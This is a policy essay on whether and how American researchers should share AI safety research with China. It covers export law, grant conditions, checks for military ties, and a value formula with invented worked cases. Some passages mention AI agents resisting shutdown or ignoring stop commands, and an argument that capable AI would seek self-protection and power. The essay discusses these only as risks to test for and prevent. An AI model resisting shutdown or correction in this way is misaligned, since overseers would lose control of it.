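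In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the White House's account of the meeting does not include that commitment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic, according to Concordia AI's summary of his views. He would prefer the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed ways to assess the risk.

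The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing and both sides agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry gave no details of its scope. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the purpose was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington suggested a wider agenda, saying the countries should "check brakes before setting off". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

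Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The leaders settled on a vaguer arrangement, establishing a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreeing to create a channel for communicating about incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that both governments confirmed this, but the White House did not define an incident. The channel seems to have taken some time to set up. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

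The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The memorandum might do more than the AI channel to contain an accident involving a Chinese drone, if officers on both sides answer each other's calls.

The most ambitious promise is also the least certain. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Public accounts of the agreement rest on his remarks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. At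 the same talks, Xi called for human control of AI, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue with China on AI but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more sceptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Washington has done something similar. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

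China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also in Concordia AI's summary, writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments designed by the United States alone. She supports mutual exchange on testing methods and incident reports, but worries that "AI security" could become an excuse to restrict scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes narrower work, such as technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises, which comes closer to sharing research than anything the governments have announced.

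### What American export law covers

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, are the main American rules on sending civilian and dual-use technology abroad. They cover information and software as well as goods, but exclude most material that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. The exclusion applies to papers on public websites, talks at open conferences and manuscripts that researchers send to journals for review. It usually applies to public code too, though some encryption software must meet extra conditions. Researchers need no licence to share excluded material, even with a reader who works for the PLA.

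The regulations also exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly. A professor who intends to publish her work can therefore discuss it with a Chinese student before it is finished. The exclusion no longer applies if she accepts restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a draft for the sponsor's own trade secrets, but if it has the power to block the paper, the exclusion doesn't cover the work. Much of what AI companies do isn't covered either, because they keep their most valuable methods secret.

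For secret technology, the next step is to check the Commerce Control List, which describes the items that need a licence and the countries they need one for. Most ordinary methods for training or testing a chatbot have no entry of their own, so an American company can often send them to China without a licence, unless the recipient or intended use triggers a separate restriction.

If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, or lets the colleague read controlled source code on a screen, US law treats it as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to sharing with permanent residents of the United States or people with refugee status. It matters a good deal in AI because so many researchers at American institutions come from China. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers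 working in the United States had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in America.

The State Department applies stricter rules to weapons. It controls both technical data about weapons and help with them, and its policy is to refuse requests to share either with China. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly because he had let a Chinese graduate student work with restricted data from a US Air Force drone project. Roth's field was plasma physics, but a safety researcher who tested a target-recognition system under a similar contract would face the same rules.

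The last step is to check who will receive the technology. The Entity List identifies organisations to which exports require special licences, and the Commerce Department has put many Chinese universities with defence ties on it. The department added Z.ai in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the Beijing safety dialogue in 2024, two months later. Sending even ordinary unpublished software to a listed organisation usually requires a licence. But the list restricts only items that the regulations cover, so a listed university can still read published papers.

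The table applies these rules to a new detector of unfamiliar input.

| How an American shares the detector | Usual position under the export rules |
|---|---|
| Posts the paper and code online | No licence, whoever reads them |
| Discusses a result meant for publication with a Chinese student | No licence, if nobody has restricted publication |
| Explains a company's secret version to a Chinese engineer | An export to China, but one that needs a licence only if the technology or recipient is restricted |
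| Emails the secret version to a university on the Entity List | Usually needs a licence |
| Helps a Chinese company fit it to a missile | Needs State Department approval, which American policy refuses |

Fear of breaking these rules can stop exchanges that the rules allow. After the Commerce Department listed Huawei in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large professional society, told journal editors not to use the company's employees as peer reviewers. It reversed this within days, once the department clarified the rules. The department later made an exception that lets Americans share some technology with listed organisations when writing technical standards. This helps with the protocols that many experts consider the safest subject for cooperation.

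The list's reach has also changed with trade relations. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Washington suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce, and in September 2026 the two leaders agreed to extend the truce by two months. A laboratory planning a joint project therefore has to check whether the rule is in force as well as whether its partner is on the list.

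Lawfare points out that entity listings, sanctions and prosecutions restrict what goes into China but cannot change the subsidies and other incentives that shape what Chinese developers release. American rules therefore have little influence over whether a Chinese company studies safety or publishes a model without safeguards.

### Controls on AI models

The US government has tried twice to control access to closed AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

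The Commerce Department acted again on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic models including Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Neither measure restricted published safety research.

Controls like these can still obstruct safety work, because testers need access to a model to evaluate it. Concordia AI, in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for dangerous abilities and loss of control. A lasting ban on foreign access would prevent Chinese groups like it from testing new American models, although it could also stop Chinese companies from training their own models on the American models' outputs.

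### Conditions on research money

An American researcher who complies with export law may still lose a grant over a Chinese partner. Presidential memorandum NSPM-33, issued in January 2021, required federal agencies to make applicants disclose foreign jobs, funding and affiliations. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 made members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" ineligible for federal research awards. In these programs, a country such as China pays researchers abroad and sets conditions such as transferring intellectual property or hiding the arrangement. Neither measure bans writing a paper with a Chinese colleague.

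Some agencies are stricter. The Defense Department reviews applicants' foreign ties even when it pays for fundamental research, and publishes a list of foreign institutions it considers a problem. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China or Chinese-owned companies unless it gets special permission. A university funded by several agencies may find it simplest to follow the strictest agency's rules for all its research, and so turn down projects that another agency would have accepted.

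The US and Chinese governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024 but limited it to basic research. The American side said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, so university researchers who want to study AI safety together must mostly arrange it themselves.

### What China keeps from leaving

China restricts outgoing research too. Its 2021 Data Security Law controls the transfer of "important data", a category that each sector defines. Rules from 2018 also require publicly funded scientists to give their data to their institution before submitting it to a foreign journal. In 2024 Beijing made it easier to export data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A record of a factory robot accident might qualify, but a record of a power grid accident probably would not.

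The newest limits concern AI models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The options ranged from registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models in China. RANE reports that officials also considered making it a national security offence to leak proprietary AI technology. Sinica Podcast discussed possible limits on sending training data and model weights abroad. By the end of October, Concordia AI was analysing what it called "China's new AI export controls"; its headline described them as "not the end of open weight".

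Restrictions on researchers' travel may matter more than restrictions on data. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. American officials have the same worry about American researchers visiting China. If both governments keep their best engineers at home, the people at joint meetings will increasingly be those who know least about the newest systems.

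### Checking a partner's military links

Universities and companies usually start screening a partner by checking its name against official lists. Evidence of military links includes defence laboratories on campus, security clearances for weapons work, past papers with PLA authors and contracts with the armed forces.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, collected much of this information in its *China Defence Universities Tracker*, which gives each institution a risk rating. It rates Tsinghua as very high risk, citing the university's defence research. Tsinghua is also central to China's AI safety community, and its staff contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*. Excluding everyone at institutions rated high risk would therefore exclude many of the Chinese researchers Americans most want to talk to about safety. A university's rating is also weak evidence about a particular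 professor, who may have no contact with its missile laboratory.

Checks can also miss real ties. In *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), Alex Joske found that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists to study and work abroad since 2007, and that some had hidden their military affiliation by naming institutes that did not exist. Checking official lists would not have identified those scientists. A list of well-known defence universities would also have missed some of the universities that won PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, because they had no well-documented defence ties.

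Nobody seems to have measured how often these checks go wrong, but arithmetic shows why errors could be common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible partners have serious military ties. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the other 900 will flag 80 + 135 = 215 partners. Only 37% of those flagged have serious ties, and the check misses 20 partners that do. Looser criteria would wrongly flag fewer partners but miss more of those with serious ties.

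The rules can seriously harm individuals. American agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations in a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. A 2020 presidential order bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support military-civil fusion. It applies to most science and technology fields, whether or not a student's own project has any military use. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, estimated that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

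A better check would cover the project as well as the partner. Evaluating how often chatbots give false medical advice carries little risk, even if the partner's university has a missile laboratory. Joint work on recognising disguised vehicles would be risky however clean the partner's record, because the PLA could read the results.

### Would China find the results anyway?

The argument for openness is that withholding research gains little because Chinese scientists would soon discover the same things. They are capable of it. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

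Reasoning models are a useful test of how quickly this can happen. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025 and published its method. DeepSeek's work may not have been fully independent, since OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible and later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Even so, OpenAI's secrecy did not stop a Chinese company from releasing a comparable model within about four months.

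RAND's reply that even a few months can matter is consistent with the same case. If keeping a secret gains four months, its value depends on what happens in those months. Four months makes little difference to a missile programme that takes ten years. But many of the PLA's requests for AI prototypes set deadlines of three to six months, so a useful method could arrive a whole round of prototypes earlier. And if AI systems begin to speed up research, four months could be worth far more in 2027 than it was in 2024.

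Withholding a method also delays its safety benefit. If the method prevents agents from deleting their users' files, Chinese users go without that protection for the same four months. RAND's reply is therefore strongest for methods with a large military use and weak for those that mainly prevent accidents.

How soon Chinese researchers would find a result on their own probably also depends on the subject. Chinese companies, universities and the PLA are all interested in robustness, so an American paper on it is unlikely to be far ahead of Chinese work. Loss of control has received less official attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because the danger seemed unlikely in the near term. Chinese regulators had begun to flag the risk by September 2026, according to the newsletter's headlines,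 but research takes time to follow official interest.

If that pattern holds, the argument that China will discover everything on its own anyway is most accurate for the research that most worries American generals. Sharing research on keeping advanced AI under control, which China might take longer to develop, would make a larger difference to safety. It would also give up more lead time if the PLA wanted the same methods for AI agents that command other machines.

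### What closing one channel achieves

Restricting one channel does little when another remains open. Suppose a public paper has a 90% chance of reaching PLA engineers who could use it, and a private workshop on the same result has an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one reaches them is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 92%. Cancelling the workshop lowers it to 90%. If the researchers had planned to share the result only at the workshop, cancelling it would have lowered the chance from 20% to zero.

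Conversations often convey things that papers leave out. Researchers seldom publish their failed experiments, so a short answer about which settings did not work can save someone weeks. People who work together also pass on knowledge that no paper contains. A visiting engineer might learn how a laboratory prepares its data or which of its published methods it actually uses. These details are the main reason to be careful about joint projects, even when every result will be public.

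Private exchange also has benefits that publication doesn't. A Chinese developer who doubts an American safety method can ask its inventor what its drawbacks are and where it fails, and may then be more willing to use it. American researchers can learn which safeguards Chinese companies apply in practice, which published policies don't show. And when a model does something dangerous, a person who already knows someone at the other country's laboratory can warn them the same day, even if the official channel isn't working.

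## How can a decision be made case by case?

American law leaves most decisions about sharing safety research to the people who produce it, so a laboratory or professor with a new result needs a way to decide whether to share it. Governments already weigh openness against harm when they review exports, dangerous biology and research grants. None of these reviews would suit AI safety research without changes, but their records show what a procedure needs and where it is likely to fail.

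### How existing reviews work

A company that wants to send controlled technology abroad applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Defense, Energy and State Departments can each review the application and recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without a decision. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee chaired by a Commerce civil servant, and then to more senior officials if necessary. Disputes over whom to put on the Entity List follow a similar path and can reach the President, according to the export rules reproduced by CustomsMobile.

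According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau processed about 30,500 export license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. That was within the 90 days the law allows but up from 38 days in 2023, according to a letter of complaint published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Applications involving China take longer. Shepardson of Reuters reported that in the 2022 budget year the government approved 69.9% of them and took 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American technology exporters, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days, but only 31 companies gave substantive answers.

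These figures measure speed and strictness, not whether the decisions were right. Even strictness is hard to measure. CSET found that approval rates depend on which data an analyst leaves out.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found two problems that a review of AI research could easily repeat. Officials outside Commerce had trouble getting all the relevant information, so they sometimes recommended denying a licence just to trigger the dispute process, in which everyone receives more information. BIS had also removed licence conditions without consulting the departments that had agreed to them. It acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply. Defense Department officials discovered the changes only when they searched old cases for precedents.

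Biology offers a closer comparison, because its reviews cover research as well as exports. A 2024 American policy on dual-use biology was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the president ordered officials the day before to revise or replace it within 120 days. They published the replacement in July 2026, more than ten months late.

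The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous in specified ways. A scientist whose project might fall under the ban must first analyse its risks and benefits with a committee of at least five experts at her institution. If an agency wants to fund the project, she and the committee write a full assessment and a risk-reduction plan, which can include limits on sharing information. A single independent body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. That body must report publicly every year and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern.

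It is too early to judge the new system, since institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees. Its predecessor had a poor record. According to the magazine Reason (2025), a federal panel created to review dangerous pathogen research examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Federally funded work on coronaviruses in Wuhan never reached the panel. A careful panel helps little if researchers or funders don't recognise which cases to send it, so audits of supposedly harmless projects may matter as much as the reviews.

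The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American funder of basic research, tried a more flexible approach. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) set out a review in which analysts check applicants for foreign positions and funding of concern, and for undisclosed ties. A team of five or six then considers whether the research has foreseeable military or other national security uses. Zhang (2024), in *Getting to 'Yes'*, reports that NSF wanted to reduce risks instead of rejecting projects. For example, NSF might ask researchers to give up a worrying source of money, or to report more often so that it would notice if a project became sensitive.

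Congress asked NSF for a list of sensitive research areas, but its scientific advisers thought a list would restrict too much or miss less obvious risks. Reviewing each project separately also had drawbacks. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year, and its research security chief was "very nervous" about applying the process to all of them. A former White House science adviser warned that applicants would word their proposals to avoid a review.

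In July 2026, NSF announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that it would ban the researchers it funds from working on NSF projects with organisations on several government lists, because reducing the risks was "not sufficient". Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. NSF based the change on the government's reasons for listing the organisations, not on results from TRUST, so it does not show that case-by-case review had failed. In August, Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* still described TRUST as in use. By December, NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*,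 but research groups warned that the rest could still discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

AI laboratories also review what they publish, though outsiders know little about how. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, released smaller versions and watched for misuse. Two graduate students built and published a similar model about six months later, so withholding GPT-2 delayed access to such a model by only that long. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. Because laboratories may withhold papers for commercial reasons, a decision to withhold one is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

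Sometimes no government agency assesses the wider risks of a technology. In 2009, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, GE Hitachi applied to build a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. Laser enrichment promised smaller plants that used less energy, which might also make a secret plant easier to hide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked how the company handled classified information but left the wider danger to the rest of the executive branch, which ignored it, and the commission granted the licence in 2012. The only assessment by anyone who knew the process in detail came from GE Hitachi, and it was reportedly seven pages long, including three of author biographies.

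### Eight steps for one result

A procedure for AI safety research can borrow much from these reviews, but it also needs steps that none of them requires. The table applies the procedure to an invented example, a method that makes AI agents pause before doing anything they cannot undo.

| Step | What a reviewer might write | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact item | A paper, training code and 5,000 training examples | Export licensing |
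| 2. Name the harm it prevents | Agents deleting files or sending money by mistake | Biology reviews weigh benefits; naming a specific accident is new |
| 3. Identify who would use it | Chinese cloud companies, and PLA units building planning agents | Existing reviews look for dangerous users; looking for helpful ones is new |
| 4. Estimate the military gain | Almost none for a missile, some for an agent that directs drones | Export licensing and TRUST |
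| 5. Ask what is already public | Similar papers, but no training examples | Export law exempts published work; estimating the months gained is new |
| 6. Choose the least revealing form and channel | The paper alone, posted online | Partly from biology, where plans can limit information sharing |
| 7. Set conditions and a review date | Reconsider the code in six months | Export licensing and biology |
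| 8. Record the reasons | One page, including the estimates | Biology, where agencies keep records for auditors |

The decision is often easier when the reviewer knows exactly what would be shared. "Agent safety" is too broad to judge as a whole, but a reviewer can compare the risk of sharing a paper with the risk of sharing its code. Naming a specific accident that the method would have prevented helps to catch work that is labeled as safety research but does little to improve safety. If nobody can name one, the benefit is probably small.

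To identify likely users, reviewers need to ask why a Chinese company would adopt the method. A company may reject a method that needs too much computing power or solves a problem the company doesn't think it has. To assess the military gain, reviewers can use the earlier questions about hostile conditions, goals and military equipment, and consider what else limits the PLA.

The search for what is already public should include papers in Chinese, because a reviewer who reads only English could easily overestimate how far ahead an American result is. If an equally useful version is already available, the review can end, since publishing another would reveal almost nothing new.

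Conditions need a means of enforcement. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered exports of some advanced chips case by case if the exporters meet security, testing and production criteria, according to Miller & Chevalier. The department can at least refuse the next shipment to a buyer who breaks its terms. A researcher who has posted a paper can no longer withhold it, so a review date is useful only for material she has not yet shared.

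A written record lets later reviewers treat similar cases alike and lets researchers see what to change. By contrast, the committee that settles export licensing disputes works behind closed doors. A former chair wrote, in an article published by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, that this process does not help companies work out which transactions to pursue.

### Putting the estimates together

The estimates from these steps fit into a simple formula. No government uses it, but it shows which disagreements affect the decision:

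value = T(aS − mM) − L

T is the lead time that sharing gives up, in months. a is the chance that civilian developers would adopt the result, and m is the chance that the military would. S is the monthly safety benefit to the country that shares if civilian developers adopt it, and M is the monthly military harm if the military does. L is the harm from any secrets that sharing exposes. S, M and L are in the same arbitrary units, so only their relative sizes matter. A positive value favours sharing.

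S must already account for wider deployment, so it is negative if a method leads Chinese companies to run so many more systems that accidents increase. Whether S includes accidents that harm only people in China depends on how much the sharing government cares about them.

Besides designs and passwords, L includes information about a country's weaknesses and strengths. Guest and Williams warn that a country could reveal that the AI systems running its critical infrastructure are easy to disrupt, and a rival would then know what to attack. A rival that learns a country has excellent AI defences against hacking may invest in other ways to attack.

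The formula also applies to the argument that China would find a result anyway. If that is true, the lead time T is short, which shrinks both the safety benefit and the military harm. Suppose the expected benefit is 4 a month, the expected military harm is 2 a month, and sharing exposes secrets worth 2. With a lead time of nine months, the value of sharing is 9 × (4 − 2) − 2 = 16. With three months it is 4, and with one month it is zero, because the loss from exposing secrets stays the same. So if China would soon discover a harmful method, sharing it would do little harm, but it might not do any good either.

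Using one lead time for everyone is a simplification. The PLA might have found a method for recognising targets within three months, while Chinese chatbot companies might have taken a year to find a related method for detecting false answers. A reviewer should then multiply the civilian benefit by 12 and the PLA's gain by 3. A Chinese laboratory could use the same formula to decide what to share with Americans, with M as the gain to American forces.

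### Three worked cases

All the numbers in these cases are invented. The final row repeats the shutdown case with a higher estimate of its military use.

| Item | T | a | S | m | M | L | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format for reporting AI incidents | 12 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 33.8 |
| Detection of unfamiliar images | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | −15.6 |
| Training to accept shutdown | 9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
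| The same training, with greater military use | 9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | −30.8 |

The incident-report format is an easy case. Its value is 12 × (0.6 × 5 − 0.1 × 1) − 1 = 33.8. The small deduction for secrets is there because the format's examples might reveal something about American laboratories. S could fall from 5 to about 0.3 before the value reached zero, so reviewers who disagree about the exact benefit can still agree to share the format.

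For the image detector, the calculation is 6 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 6) = −15.6. M is high because the PLA wants better target recognition. The value would be positive if the chance of military adoption were below about 17%, which might be true of a detector that works only on text. Reviewers should therefore examine how hard it would be to adapt this detector to radar or drone cameras.

Training to accept shutdown has a high S because it addresses loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI system better than people at intellectual work would have reason to protect itself and gather power, since both help with almost any final goal. On the lower estimate of military use, sharing is worth 9 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 4) − 2 = 16. The higher estimate assumes that the PLA has kept AI agents away from its drones because it cannot reliably shut them down, and would deploy them if it could.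 Sharing is then worth 9 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.9 × 8) − 2 = −30.8.

The safety benefit is the same in both calculations, so two people can agree about the danger of losing control of AI and still disagree about sharing the method because they have different beliefs about the PLA. Evidence about what keeps Chinese commanders from using AI agents might settle that disagreement, but general arguments for openness or secrecy won't.

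In this case, it makes sense to look first for evidence of how much the PLA would gain from the method (M), because that matters somewhat more than how likely the PLA is to adopt it (m). If M rises to 8 but m stays at 0.5, the value is −2. If m rises to 0.9 but M stays at 4, the value is still slightly positive, at 1.6.

### Sharing part of a result

Most decisions allow options between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Acton describes three strategies that countries have used for nuclear technology: developing it and refusing to transfer it, selling it under conditions such as international monitoring, or refraining from developing it and encouraging others to do the same. Bucknall and colleagues similarly note that an AI safety project with enough dual-use potential might not be worth pursuing even alone. Abandoning the work would be an overreaction for most safety research, because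 a laboratory can usually share a less sensitive part of the result.

A laboratory can publish a finding without the code. For example, it could report that agents often ignore a stop command after a long task, and explain the cause, without releasing its training program. Chinese developers would learn that they have a problem and roughly how to solve it. However, withholding code delays both civilian and military engineers, and skilled teams with AI coding tools may need only days or weeks to rebuild it. Withholding code makes most sense when it contains something that the paper doesn't, such as an interface to a weapon or the results of months of careful tuning.

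Another option is to share a test without the method for passing it. Chinese companies could use a shutdown test to find out whether their agents resist being switched off, then fix the problem with their own methods. Suppose the test alone has a monthly safety benefit of 4 instead of 10 and a military harm of 1, and reveals no secrets. Even with a 90% chance of military adoption, sharing it is worth 9 × (0.4 × 4 − 0.9 × 1) = 6.3. That is less than the optimistic estimate for sharing the full method, but it avoids the large loss in the pessimistic estimate. This doesn't work for tests of dangerous skills, because a developer can use them to train a model in those skills.

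Delay is useful only if something will change in the meantime. If the monthly benefit of sharing exceeds the monthly military harm, each month of waiting loses value, and if the harm is greater, it is better not to share at all. But waiting can give reviewers time to learn which is greater. If the two estimates for shutdown training are equally likely, sharing it immediately has an average value of (16 − 30.8) ÷ 2 = −7.4. If analysts could find out within three months which estimate is right, the laboratory would share only in the favourable case, with six months of lead time left, for a value of 6 × 2 − 2 = 10. That case has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Delay also makes sense when a paper describes a security flaw that engineers can repair before publication.

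Publishing a result differs from giving it only to China, because a public method also helps American laboratories, hospitals in India and anyone else who uses AI. If publishing the image detector brought benefits worth 20 outside China, the total value would be −15.6 + 20 = 4.4, and publishing it would be better than withholding it. The negative value for China alone would still be a good reason not to send engineers to help a Chinese company install the detector. Publication may also help other hostile armies and criminals, so a complete estimate has to include that harm.

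Some methods might be worth sharing only after a crisis, when the danger is obvious and Chinese developers are more likely to adopt a remedy. Similarly, American officials gave Pakistan security equipment for its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001 made the risk of theft seem urgent. But the first accident may be the one it was most important to prevent, and engineers who have never worked together will struggle to pass on complicated know-how in an emergency. A laboratory that plans to wait should at least prepare the material before a crisis and agree with its government on who would send it.

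A government could also ask for something in return, such as the results of Chinese safety tests. Promises about how the recipient will use a method are harder to enforce. Acton explains that inspectors can monitor civilian nuclear plants partly by accounting for the uranium that enters and leaves, because its quantity stays the same outside a reactor. If some is missing, the country may have diverted it. Software can't be tracked this way, because a company can copy a program for the PLA and still have the original. It is therefore safer to exchange finished material than to transfer something on the promise that it won't be used in weapons. Bargaining can also meet political objections, and Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain about making concessions to China just to hold talks.

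### Objections to weighing cases this way

Nobody can know these numbers accurately, and loss of control is especially hard to estimate. Suppose one reviewer sets S at 10, based on a one-in-100,000 monthly chance of a catastrophe that would do a million units of harm. Another reviewer, who thinks the chance is ten times smaller, would set S at 1. On the lower estimate of military use, that change would reduce the value of shutdown training from 16 to −16.4. No record of such catastrophes exists to show which reviewer is right.

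Someone who withholds a method without estimating its effects is still assuming that its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. The best use of the formula is to try low and high values and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, as with incident reports, the uncertainty matters little. If it changes, reviewers know which values to investigate, or can choose a form of sharing that would do limited harm if they are wrong.

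A worse danger is that people will choose numbers to justify a decision they have already made. Asking two reviewers to estimate the numbers separately, before either calculates the total, would make this harder and show where they disagree.

Reviewers may also have personal reasons to favour secrecy. An official who approves a method that later appears in a Chinese missile can expect blame, while few people will ever know that a withheld method could have prevented an accident. Political pressure can strengthen this incentive. BIS reports as an achievement that it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration.

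But the old pathogen panel approved nearly everything it saw, so reviewers aren't inevitably biased towards secrecy. Their bias depends partly on who they are and what their superiors expect. NSF's advisers warned in 2019 that closing American science to foreigners would be a mistake, and TRUST's designers told staff not to restrict useful work out of excessive caution. A review of AI safety research could require written reasons for withholding a result as well as for sharing it, and could let researchers publish if the reviewers miss their deadline.

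A more practical objection is that review delays publication at home. Two months matters a great deal in a field where a method can be out of date within a year. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 safety papers a year, of which two would give the PLA a serious advantage. If every paper waits two months for a full review, the 98 harmless papers are delayed by a total of 196 months. If a quick check sends only ten papers to full review, including the two sensitive ones, that total falls to 16 months. The quick check could miss a sensitive paper, but that risk is probably worth taking for most laboratories, especially if somebody later examines a random sample of the papers that passed.

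Chinese readers may distrust any research shared through this process. In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) attacked NSF's planned ban on working with listed organisations. Hu argued that China was the main target, perhaps the only one, and that NSF was stretching lists that had never prohibited joint research. He also predicted that American scientists would avoid Chinese partners whom the ban did not cover. If Washington offers China a few safety methods while restricting ordinary scientific work, Chinese officials may well question the purpose of those methods.

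Distrust can change the value of sharing because it is more likely to discourage civilian companies than military engineers. If the chance of civilian adoption fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the value of sharing the incident-report format would drop to 3.8. For shutdown training, a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower the value from 16 to −2. American reviewers should therefore ask Chinese researchers what they would use, which they can do in unofficial talks. Publishing the criteria for withholding research would also help. It would not remove the suspicion, but Chinese critics could dispute specific criteria instead of a secret decision.

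### Who should decide, and how they would notice mistakes

For most papers, the researcher and one colleague outside the project could complete the eight steps in an hour or two. Difficult cases should go to a small committee at the laboratory or university. The committee needs someone who understands the method, someone who knows Chinese AI well enough to judge lead time, someone who knows how armies use such systems, and someone whose job is to argue for the safety benefit. Commercial managers can explain what would reveal a trade secret, but they should not decide alone, since a company may call a paper dangerous mainly to keep the result from competitors.

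Laboratories will rarely know what intelligence agencies know about the PLA. A government office could advise them within a fixed time, without the power to veto lawful publication. For TRUST, NSF considered a similar arrangement in which national security officials would observe the review team or join it without a vote. Governments should make the decision themselves when a project uses classified information or measurements of real weapons, or gives Chinese engineers access to government systems. A committee from both countries could oversee a long joint project, as one did for American and Russian weapons scientists.

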